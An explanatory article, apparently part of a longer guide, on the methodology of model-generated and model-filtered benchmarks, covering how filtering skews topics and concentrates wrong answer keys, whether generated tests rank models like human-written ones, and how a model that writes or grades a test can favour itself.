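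By default, the software deletes suspected hallucinations and keeps easy items. NVIDIA notes that suspected hallucinations typically need human review, so turning automatic removal off at first is safer. The software still saves every score and flag, so the builder can read the flagged items before deciding what to delete.

### Filtering can narrow the subject

A verifier may reject a sound item because it is weak in the subject. Suppose a builder has 500 sound questions on contract law and 500 on maritime law. The verifier is strong in contract law and accepts 90% of those questions, but only half of the maritime ones. The finished test has 450 contract questions and 250 maritime ones, so the maritime share falls from 50% to 36%. A model that correctly answers 90% of contract questions and 60% of maritime questions now scores 79% instead of 75%. The real distortion would probably be larger,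 because the surviving maritime questions are the ones the verifier could handle.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps a harmful request only if models from at least two of five families refuse it. This rule helps confirm that the request is harmful, but it also excludes harmful requests that most models fail to recognise, which may be the most valuable ones for a safety test.

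Removing easy items can also change the balance of topics. The published acceptance rates for *Backtrader-Bench* imply these counts:

| Type of question | Drafts | Kept | Share of drafts | Share of final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades when two average prices cross | 43 | 20 | 44% | 53% |
| The same, with a rule for when to sell | 19 | 4 | 19% | 11% |
| Orders with automatic limits | 15 | 9 | 15% | 24% |
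| Five other types | 21 | 5 | 21% | 13% |

Questions about orders with automatic limits passed the filter most often because their answers depend on details of how Backtrader executes those orders. That suits a benchmark meant to test whether models can use the library. But the set has only one question on slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price of a trade) and none on strategies that buy when a price passes its recent high, so a good score is little evidence that a model can handle those topics.

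### Hard items include more wrong keys

When a strong model misses an item, either the model or the answer key may be wrong. The better the model, the more likely the key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the sound items correctly and happens to match 5% of the wrong keys. It misses 95 of the 950 sound items and 47 or 48 of the 50 faulty ones. If the builder keeps only the items the model missed, about a third of the items in the new test have wrong keys, up from 5%.

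In general, if $w$ is the share of items with wrong keys, $a$ is the model's accuracy on sound items and $m$ is the share of wrong keys that it matches, then

$$\text{wrong keys among missed items} = \frac{w(1-m)}{w(1-m) + (1-w)(1-a)}.$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the result depends heavily on the model's accuracy:

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items missed | Items with wrong keys missed | Wrong keys in the filtered test |
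|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 47.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 98% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% |

A builder who uses a stronger model to find harder items will collect a higher share of wrong answer keys, unless the original keys are nearly perfect. The problem was small in Islam and colleagues' benchmark, where experts found only two wrong keys among the 88 items that a strong model had missed.

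*Humanity's Last Exam*, which accepted only questions that leading models failed, shows how large the problem can become. Ansari and colleagues later reviewed 98 of its physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt in one set of runs. In 86, the question or key was faulty; in four, the grader had rejected a correct answer; and in only eight was the model wrong. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers read 99 physics questions from the same exam that were not selected for model failure, and found a wrong or physically impossible key in 16. The definitions differ, since the 86 also include ambiguous questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

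A weak grading program can also make an item look hard. In PHYBench, another physics benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The grader gave no credit, although this equals the answer key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Of the 56 PHYBench questions that the model always appeared to miss, 40 had been misgraded. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem, but a builder who filters open questions should check the grader before attributing wrong answers to the model.

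Even without a filter, wrong keys make up more of the apparent errors as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined older tests that leading models had nearly solved. On several, including the school arithmetic test GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than these models' reported error rate. The true share may be higher, because the researchers looked for faults only where a model's answer differed from the key.

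Some items that every model misses are unanswerable for other reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* reviewed exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found that some relied on an image or another question that the models weren't given.

### A filter can handicap its own model

A test made of one model's mistakes is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and 100 of their 200 misses are on the same items. If a builder keeps only the 200 items that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they scored the same on the full test. A model closely related to A that shares 160 of its misses scores 20%. On a second attempt, A might get a few items right, but it would still score far below B.

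SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019) used models to remove easy items, a method known as adversarial filtering. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) automated the process with an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite first uses a model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, tests them on the other items, and removes the items that most classifiers get right. It repeats the training and removal until few easy items remain. Scores on the filtered tests were generally lowest when the strongest model had produced the numbers.

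Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to four tests, using each of 18 models as the filter. On MNLI, a test of identifying how two sentences are logically related, most models scored 80–90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

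The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this was probably noise, because a few answers can reverse the order of models that all score near chance. But random noise would have raised some models, and no model rose when it was used as the filter. All of them dropped several places except the weakest, which already ranked too low to fall that far.

Phang and colleagues also examined the original human labels for two of the tests, in which five people had labelled each item. Stronger filters kept more of the items on which those people disagreed. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a score based on one accepted answer doesn't show which.

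Those experiments used small models trained for each task, so the size of the effect may differ today. Evidence from recent benchmarks is less direct. *ARCH-B* used screening models from four companies and then tested its final questions on other models. The other models correctly answered 59% of the questions that two screening models had got right, 41% of those that one had, and 29% of those that none had. The difficulty therefore wasn't limited to the screening models, but the other models never took the unfiltered test, so their rankings before and after filtering can't be compared.

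Screening items with one attempt per model is also noisy. During screening, four models together gave 565 correct answers to the 354 questions that ended up in *ARCH-B*. In the final evaluation, three of those models together gave 645 correct answers to the same questions, so at least 80 answers changed from wrong to right, perhaps because of luck or different settings.

*MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in medical reasoning, used a single weak model as a filter and got a different result. It built a hard set of 700 items, partly by choosing questions that GPT-4o mini got wrong in all eight attempts. Nine leading models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on this set than on the full test. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mini had to answer the questions, whereas the models under test had to judge someone else's reasoning. A filter is more likely to find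 hard items if it performs the same task as the models under test.

Correcting a test can introduce the opposite bias. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the *Humanity's Last Exam* physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had always missed, and excluded the 86 faulty ones. Any faulty question where GPT-5.6 Sol happened to match the answer key stayed in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% before the review and 78.7% after it, while Claude Fable 5 went from 47.0% to 75.7%. The final difference is small enough to be chance, but the method gave GPT-5.6 Sol an advantage. A fairer review would cover a random sample of questions, or the questions that any of the compared models missed.

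### Controls for a filtered test

A builder should save every rejected draft with a reason code, such as "wrong key", "second right answer", "too easy" or "program failed". *Backtrader-Bench* stores the question, the program's output, the solvers' answers and the reason for each decision. With these records, the builder can fix a bad rule and recover the items that rule removed without generating them again.

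A person should then read a random sample from each code. The sampling method in *MisleadQA* is a good model, although its reviewers read released items rather than rejects. Before the review began, a program chose 150 items, a fixed number from each category, without using any model's answers. Two people then answered the same three yes-or-no questions about each item, and both approved 149. One bad item in 150 gives an estimated fault rate of 0.7%, though the true rate could be almost 4%.

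How a reviewer checks a rejected item depends on its rejection code. An item marked "wrong key" needs a fresh solution. An item marked "too easy" is probably sound, so the reviewer should ask whether it covers something that the remaining items don't. If the reviewer checks 60 rejects with the same code and finds no sound items, up to about 5% of all rejects with that code could still be sound. If 20 of the 60 are sound, the rule that rejected them needs changing.

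Builders can also compare topics and difficulty before and after filtering, as in the *Backtrader-Bench* table. *ARCH-B* began with 200 drafts of each question type, but kept 56 that ask for the photograph matching a floor plan and only 23 that ask for the plan matching a set of photographs. It reports scores for each type separately, which keeps the larger groups from obscuring results for the smaller ones. When a topic shrinks too much, a builder can generate more drafts for it. NVIDIA's *Quality Validation* describes an optional check in the company's software for whether the generated questions still reflect the source text.

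To compare the difficulty of the drafts and the final test, a builder can give a random sample of the drafts and the final test to several models that were not used as filters. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure how hard the filtered test is. The main ranking should leave out the filter models, and preferably their close relatives, or at least mark them clearly.

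*JMedEthicBench* compared the five model families used in its filter with three outside models. Its researchers reasoned that if filtering gave those families a systematic advantage, all five would score above the outside models, and they attributed the actual differences to ability. But differences in ability could hide an advantage from filtering. Testing all the models on both filtered and unfiltered items would be more informative, because it would show whether the filter models' scores change more than the others'.

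A builder should publish scores for both the full set of sound items and the filtered set. If several things change at once, the builder should report a score for each step. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on 70 CritPt problems. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on 56 of those problems, using the original questions with their own answer keys and grading method. After they repaired the wording, the score was 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept. The repairs therefore account for only about five points of the rise, and most of the rest came from the new keys, the grading or the choice of problems.

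## Whether model-written tests are as hard as human-written ones and rank models alike

A test whose items have all been verified can still be too easy or rank models in the wrong order. The most direct way to check is to have a language model write new questions for the passages of a human-written test, under the same guidelines, and give both versions to the same models. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) did this with two reading tests.

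### New versions of CondaQA and DROP

CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. Each question also comes with three edited versions of its passage. One expresses the negation in other words, one changes what it applies to (so that the guitar burns too), and one removes the negation. A model that understands the negation should answer correctly for all four versions. The other test, DROP, asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage.

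Gill and colleagues generated the questions with an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. They wrote their own prompts because the instructions that crowd workers had followed worked poorly as prompts. At first, only six of 16 CondaQA questions and four of 16 DROP questions were valid, meaning they met the original guidelines. Results improved when the model wrote eight questions per passage and the pipeline kept the first to pass a set of filters, each a separate model call.

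For CondaQA, a question had to concern the negated statement, ask about something it implies, have an allowed type of answer and avoid repeating the negation. For DROP, a question had to require reasoning over more than one part of the passage, and the filters rejected multi-part questions and those that needed outside knowledge. In the end, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of about 100 DROP questions were valid. All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt's trial had been valid, so a trial that small is unreliable. Prompts also didn't transfer well between tests. A list of types of reasoning helped the model write DROP questions, but a similar list sharply reduced the share of valid CondaQA questions.

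Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared the generated questions with human-written ones. Going by the published percentages, they preferred the generated CondaQA question 11 times and the human-written one 10 times, with 10 ties. For DROP, they preferred the generated question eight times and the human-written one six times, with 18 ties. They also judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. On this evidence, the two kinds of question were about equally good.

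The difficulty comparison used only generated questions that one of the authors had found valid and for which at least two of three crowd workers gave the same answer. Five models took both versions of each test. The CondaQA results were:

| Model | Accuracy, human-written | Accuracy, model-written | All four passages right, human-written | All four passages right, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
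| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% | 37.2% | 47.7% |

The model-written version was easier for most models. The main exception was Llama, which did much worse on the complete sets of four passages. On DROP, every model scored higher on the generated questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 61.7 to 84.8 and o3-mini's from 74.3 to 90.9, on a scale that gives partial credit for answers with some of the right words.

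The DROP gap is less convincing than it looks because the human-written sample was unusually hard. When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, it scored 83.1, almost the same as on the generated ones. The generated test was therefore probably about as hard as DROP as a whole, at least for GPT-4o. The human-written sample may have been harder because it contained only questions for which other researchers had also written a more complex version.

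The CondaQA sample was more typical of its test, but the average gap in accuracy between generated and human-written questions was only seven points. Some of that gap may come from faulty human-written questions, because the generated ones had passed two extra checks. People score 91.9% on CondaQA, which is consistent with a few of its questions being faulty.

The two versions of CondaQA also ranked the models differently. GPT-4o went from last to first, and the rank correlation between the versions is −0.3. But the generated accuracies come from 59 questions, and only about five questions separate the best model from the worst, so another sample could easily have produced another order. On DROP, all five models kept their places. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their results justify caution but are too few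 to show that model-written tests generally rank models wrongly.

It is still unclear why valid questions might be too easy. The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones, and Gill and colleagues suspect that they lacked the variety and creativity of human writing. The filters may also have contributed, since a strict definition of a valid question can exclude unusual questions that are legitimately hard.

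### Tests generated from documents

Majurski and Matuszek reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 100 samples from each of 12 existing question sets and had models write new questions about the accompanying texts. A multiple-choice test that mixed questions from five generators agreed well with the human-written questions, with a rank correlation of 0.91 and a correlation between accuracies of 0.74.

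The 0.91 is a Spearman correlation of the models' average accuracies over all 12 sets, so it depends only on how the models rank. It would be the same if every model scored 20 points higher on the generated test, so it can't show that the two tests are equally hard. It also comes from only 13 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.97.

The 0.74 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It uses a separate pair for each model on each set of questions, so it includes noise that the averages smooth out. Its square is about 0.55, so scores on the human-written questions account for a little over half of the variation in scores on the generated ones. The correlation can't show equal difficulty either, because adding 20 points to every generated-question score would leave it unchanged. Models did slightly better on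 the generated questions.

Results varied widely with the generator. Llama 4 Maverick alone reached a rank correlation of 0.92, and a small Llama model reached only 0.25. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy questions that almost every model scored near 100%. Its accuracy correlation was 0.28, but its rank correlation was 0.75, so a test can have a fairly high rank correlation even when models' scores barely differ. The questions seem to have been easy because they were too detailed. They were very long, and longer questions in this study tended to be easier. The easy CondaQA questions were short, though, so length by itself is a poor guide to difficulty.

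Llama 4 Maverick reworded the questions in 11 of the 12 human-written sets and added wrong options where there were none, which could have made the two tests more alike. When models had to write their own answers, the rank correlation for the mixed test fell to 0.61.

In a second experiment, which avoided the rewording, Majurski and Matuszek used open textbooks to generate questions in six MMLU-Pro subjects and compared models' scores on them with their scores on MMLU-Pro. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation 0.78. That is good agreement for two sets of questions that shared only their subjects, especially since nine of the 120 generated questions they checked by hand had an error in the question or answer.

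### BenchMaker and its confidence formula

BenchMaker, a pipeline built by Yuan and colleagues, produces the tests that agree most closely with human-written ones. It starts from a short description of the abilities to test, without a source document. With GPT-4o mini as the generator, the correlation between models' accuracies on the generated and human-written tests was 0.94 for MATH (competition mathematics), 0.97 for MMLU-Pro and 0.96 for HellaSwag. With plain prompting, the correlations were 0.69, 0.85 and 0.82.

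BenchMaker's questions were also hard. On the 20% of mathematics questions it rated hardest, 12 models gave wrong answers 77% of the time, compared with 75% on the hardest part of MATH. BenchMaker estimates difficulty by having the generator answer each of its own questions several times and counting how often the answers differ from the key. It then uses the hardest questions as examples when generating new ones.

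Like other filters that keep the items a model misses, this method can favour items with wrong keys. Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the difficulty comes from such errors. When they added steps to correct the keys, the error rate on the hardest mathematics items fell from 63% to 52%. The steps that raised difficulty then brought it up to 77%, but a model judge's rating of the items' correctness fell from 1.02 to 0.93, on a scale where the human-written test scores 1. In a hand check of 80 items, six (7.5%) were faulty, three with a wrong key and three with no correct option.

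Yuan and colleagues therefore derived a formula for how far to trust a comparison when some items are faulty. Let $K$ be the share of faulty items, $a$ and $b$ the accuracies of models A and B on the sound ones, and $p$ the share of faulty items on which a model happens to match the recorded answer. If $p$ is the same for both models, the observed scores are

$$\bar a = (1-K)\,a + Kp, \qquad \bar b = (1-K)\,b + Kp.$$

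Subtracting one from the other removes $p$:

$$a - b = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{1-K}.$$

Faulty items therefore shrink the gap between the models. With $K = 7.5\%$, an observed lead of 5 points corresponds to a true lead of 5.4. To find out whether the lead could be luck, the next step is to divide it by its standard error. The factor $1-K$ appears in both and cancels, leaving

$$z = \frac{(\bar a - \bar b)\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{\bar a(1-\bar a) + \bar b(1-\bar b)}},$$

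where $N$ is the number of items. If A scores 70% and B scores 65% on 500 items, $z$ is about 1.69. The probability that A is really better is then roughly $\Phi(1.69) \approx 95\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper gives this probability as $1 - \Phi(z)$, which would be 5%, but that is the chance of seeing such a lead if the models were equally good.

Because $K$ cancels, Yuan and colleagues conclude that faulty items don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking, as long as they don't favour either model. This is true once the scores are known, but faults still matter when planning a test. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 75% and 70%. Those scores on 500 sound items would give 96% confidence that the first model is better. If a fifth of the items are faulty and both models match 10% of the wrong keys, the expected scores are 62% and 58%, and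 the confidence drops to 90%. The builder would need about 940 items to get back to 96%.

The assumption that $p$ is the same for both models matters more. If A matches a share $p_A$ of the wrong keys and B a share $p_B$, then

$$\bar a - \bar b = (1-K)(a-b) + K(p_A - p_B).$$

Suppose A is closely related to the generator and makes many of the same errors, so its answers match 60% of the wrong keys while B's match 10%. With $K = 7.5\%$, the faulty items alone give A a 3.75-point lead. Only 1.25 points of the 5-point lead in the example would then come from sound items, but the formula would still give 95% confidence.

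The formula also treats every item as independent, so a test with many sibling items needs its effective size in place of $N$.

### Evidence from newer generators

All of these generators date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated Gill and colleagues' comparison using a 2026 model. The closest work is *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), which tests how well programs sort library documents. Twenty-five language models generated its 62,899 documents, about a third of them in August 2026. Bommarito compared the results with those on two human-written collections, one of book passages and one of catalogue records.

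The generated documents were much easier to sort by subject. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained and tested within each collection, scored 0.88 out of 1 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the book passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. Words naming the subject appeared about three times as often in the generated documents as in the book passages, but removing them lowered scores by only about three points, so something else causes most of the gap.

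The rankings agreed better than the scores. For 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, the ranking on the generated documents had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on the book passages and 0.77 with the ranking on the catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-written collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Sorting documents is very different from answering exam questions, but the results resemble Majurski and Matuszek's in that the generated material was easier and ranked the models similarly.

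*EvalBuilder* (2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to build cheaper substitutes for existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 was best overall at preserving the original benchmarks' ranking of models, but the substitutes were far from reliable, especially for models held out from building them. In six of the ten substitutes, the gaps between models' scores were much smaller than they should have been.

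Other recent comparisons use models as judges. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two model judges preferred mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to those in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), model judges rated generated questions slightly higher than original SAT questions, perhaps because the generated ones were worded more like the judges' own writing. Neither result shows that the generated questions are harder.

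### Why a matching ranking can hide close models

Most people who consult a benchmark want to choose between a few similar models, but studies often compute rank correlations across models that differ widely in ability. Byun and Choi's test of generated distractors did this, as did BenchMaker, whose 12 test models ranged from small open chatbots from 2023 to Qwen-Plus, a much stronger commercial model.

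The Spearman correlation for $n$ models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose a generated test ranks 12 models exactly as a human-written one does, except that it reverses the top three. The first and third models each move two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.97.$$

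This equals BenchMaker's average rank correlation of 0.97, yet anyone using the test to choose among the three best models would pick the wrong one.

Chance alone can reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy. On a test of 500 items, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will beat one with 81% about a third of the time, if their errors are independent. It will almost never beat a model with 90%. Scores on model-written and human-written tests will therefore correlate highly when the models range widely in ability, even if the tests can't reliably rank the models that are close.

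In Bommarito's results, removing three of the weakest models lowered the rank correlation with the catalogue records from 0.77 to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. An early comparison of two tasks within *SHELF* gave a correlation of only 0.45 for nine small models, but this rose to 0.82 once all 24 models had finished.

When scores fall in a narrower range, as in *EvalBuilder*, close models are even harder to separate. If a generated test halves the gap between two models, it needs about four times as many items to detect the difference with the same confidence. Faulty items can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues measured each item's discrimination, the correlation between success on that item and success on the rest of the test. Questions by GPT-5 mini had the fewest faults (3.5%) and the highest average discrimination (0.30), while those by Qwen3-Next had the most faults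 (14.1%) and the lowest discrimination (0.19). The correlation between faults and discrimination was −0.62 across all six generators, but with so few generators this could easily be chance.

A builder should therefore report how often the two tests rank pairs of models with close scores in the same order, along with the overall correlation. It also helps to know how consistently the human-written test ranks models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) measures this by drawing two random samples of the same size from one benchmark and comparing the rankings they give. If the top three models often differ between two such samples, a generated test of that size is unlikely to match the human-written test's top three more reliably.

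### What evidence of validity would look like

Even perfect agreement with a human-written test is only one kind of evidence for construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Only 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These shares are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52).

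Bean and colleagues describe several kinds of validity, most of them from psychological testing. For a generated test of reading comprehension, the evidence could include:

| Kind of validity | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover all the important parts of the ability | Enough questions require inference, and not just a fact stated in one sentence |
| Convergent | Scores agree with those on tests of similar abilities | Close models come out in the same order on a good human-written reading test |
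| Discriminant | Scores agree less with those on tests of different abilities | The ranking differs from that on a test of arithmetic or general knowledge |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | Models with higher scores make fewer mistakes when they summarise new reports |

Bean and colleagues also recommend studying the errors models make. Errors on a reading question support the test's validity if they come from misunderstanding the passage, but if models put the answer in the wrong format, the test is partly measuring something else.

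Studies of generated tests have concentrated on convergent validity (whether a test agrees with other tests of the same ability) and mostly neglected discriminant validity (whether it agrees less with tests of different abilities). Majurski and Matuszek also generated tests from two academic papers, one about robotic hands and the other about benchmark questions that leak into training data. The two multiple-choice tests ranked the models with a correlation of 0.91, the same as between the generated and human-written questions in their main experiment. Strong models tend to do well at everything, so two tests can rank models alike without measuring the same ability. A builder who claims that a generated test measures a particular subject should show that it agrees better with a human-written test of that subject than with an equally long test of another subject.

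## Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

A builder who uses a leading model to write a test usually wants to rank that model on it too. Having written the test may give the model an advantage or a handicap, known as self-bias. You can't detect self-bias from the model's score alone, since a high score may only mean that the test is easy.

### Measuring self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compare a model's standing on the test it wrote with its standing on a trusted human-written one. Standing here means the model's score divided by the average score of a group of reference models:

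$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\bar s_{\text{own}}} - \frac{s_{\text{human}}}{\bar s_{\text{human}}},$$

where $s$ is the model's score on each test and $\bar s$ is the reference models' average. In this invented example, model A wrote the second test, and the three models also serve as the reference group:

| Model | Human-written test | Standing | Test written by A | Standing | Change |
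|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 0.900 | 80% | 1.000 | +0.100 |
| B | 70% | 1.000 | 78% | 0.975 | −0.025 |
| C | 77% | 1.100 | 82% | 1.025 | −0.075 |
| Average | 70% | 1.000 | 80% | 1.000 | 0 |

Model A scored 17 points higher on the test it wrote, but the average score also rose by 10 points, so much of A's gain came from the test being easier. A's self-bias is 0.10, which adds 8 points on a test with an average of 80%, enough to put A ahead of model B.

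The formula can also indicate bias where there is none. If A's test were so easy that all three models scored 98%, A's standing would again be 1 and its self-bias 0.10, although the test favoured no model. Any test that narrows the gaps between scores makes weak models look favoured and strong ones look disadvantaged. Giving A some tests written by other models helps to distinguish this effect from real bias, because narrower gaps would raise A's standing on those tests too.

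### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write multiple-choice tests with BenchMaker and then take one another's tests. Measured against MATH and MMLU-Pro, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 70%, these biases equal about seven and four percentage points, respectively.

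A few models had a lower standing on most or all of the generated tests than on the human-written one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leakage, since a model that saw MATH in training would have an inflated standing on the human-written test. A detection method called ConStat flagged the same models, but it predicts a model's score on the human-written test from its scores on synthetic ones, so it partly measures the same gap again. Squeezed scores could also explain the pattern if the affected models were strong.

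The researchers changed one part of a test at a time to separate the sources of self-bias. When they needed new wording or new answer keys, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human writers and annotators.

| Source | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human-written questions and keys, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |
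| Choice of questions | The model's own questions, with wording and keys from o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions, with keys from the model | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answer keys account for two-thirds of the total in mathematics and four-fifths in language understanding. These shares are rough, because the parts add up to more than the self-bias they are meant to explain (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). A model may also produce more wrong keys for questions it didn't write than for its own, because it can avoid writing problems it can't solve.

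Yuan and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. The generators pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions, and reconsidered their own keys after seeing other models' answers. Finally, the researchers mixed items from several generators. This table shows the average self-bias after each change, with HellaSwag as the human-written test of common sense:

| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
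|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Reworded questions | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Reconsidered keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with an equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with a weighted mix | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Reconsidering the answer keys removed only 8% of the bias in mathematics, even though wrong keys seemed to cause most of it. This is probably because few keys improved. The share of correct keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, and each generator still chose the final version of its own keys.

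Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing generators, largely through dilution, since a model that writes a seventh of the items has its advantage on only a seventh of the test. An equal mix of three generators left a self-bias of 0.031, and a mix of seven left 0.008. Writing more items per topic didn't change the self-bias of an equal mix, because self-bias isn't a sampling error.

The weighted mix gives more influence to generators whose tests agree with the combined result, so it needs no human-written test. But it could reward an error that most of the generators share. An average bias near zero can also hide a gain for one model and a loss for another. The rise in correlation with scores on human-written tests, from 0.79 to 0.94 in mathematics, is therefore more reassuring.

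### Why a wrong key can help its author

Take the finance item about a payment of 1,000 due in two years, which is worth 907.03 today. Suppose model P wrongly uses simple interest 60% of the time and answers 909.09, gets the right answer 30% of the time, and answers 1,102.50 otherwise. Model Q gives the same three answers 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. If P writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the chance that the two agree is

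$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46.$$

Q agrees with P's answer key only 34% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). P gets the higher score even though Q is more than twice as likely to be right.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version. For $T$ models, let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$. The average chance of matching one's own key exceeds the average over all pairs of key-writer and solver by

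$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2,$$

which is never negative. This holds for the average and not for every model, since an indecisive model may match a confident model's keys more often than its own. The expression is zero when all the models answer alike. Similarly, a close relative of P would often make the same slip and approve the key.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often 71 models chose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Other things being equal, the rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, though the difference was nearly seven points in a larger set of open models. When the researchers scored models against another model's answers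 instead of the real keys, models weaker than that model scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, and stronger models scored too low.

### Writing the test and judging the answers

Grading can be another source of self-bias when the model that writes a test also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied both roles in translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three translated them. The main experiments tested translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. In a pair such as Chinese and English, nearly every translation got top marks, which left little room for bias.

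Xu and colleagues measure self-bias in ranking places:

$$\text{bias} = \text{rank a model gives itself} - \text{average rank the other two give it}.$$

A negative number means that the model favours itself. If Claude ranks itself 1.1 on average and the others rank it 1.7, its bias is −0.6. The comparison is with the other models' opinions, which may be biased too. To separate the two roles, the researchers replaced the model with something independent in one role at a time:

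| Model's role | Source texts | Judge of the translations | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | The model | MetricX-QE, a separate scoring program | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the answers | Human-written | The model | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | The model | The model | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the table supports this only in part. All three models were significantly more biased when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the test. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were less biased when doing both jobs than when only judging, and only Claude's bias when doing both exceeded the sum of its two separate biases. The researchers caution that the judging results aren't directly comparable with the others because the texts differ.

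When a model both wrote the test and scored the answers, it always ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues state that writing the test alone can change the ranking, but the rankings they publish all come from models that did both. The claim is plausible for models ranked close together, because GPT-4.1's bias from writing the test was about a quarter of a place, while second and third place in Gemini's ranking were 0.04 of a place apart.

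The writing bias seems to come from the models' poor command of a language. Over a fifth of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts were full of repetition. One text repeated an Aymara word dozens of times, and Gemini smoothly translated the whole string as "carrying out various other activities". When the models wrote their source texts in English, the writing bias almost disappeared, ranging from −0.08 to 0.05. The bias was also smaller when texts were more varied. GPT-4.1's was −0.30 on the quarter of its texts that most resembled one another and −0.20 on the most varied quarter.

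### Evidence from tests with fixed keys

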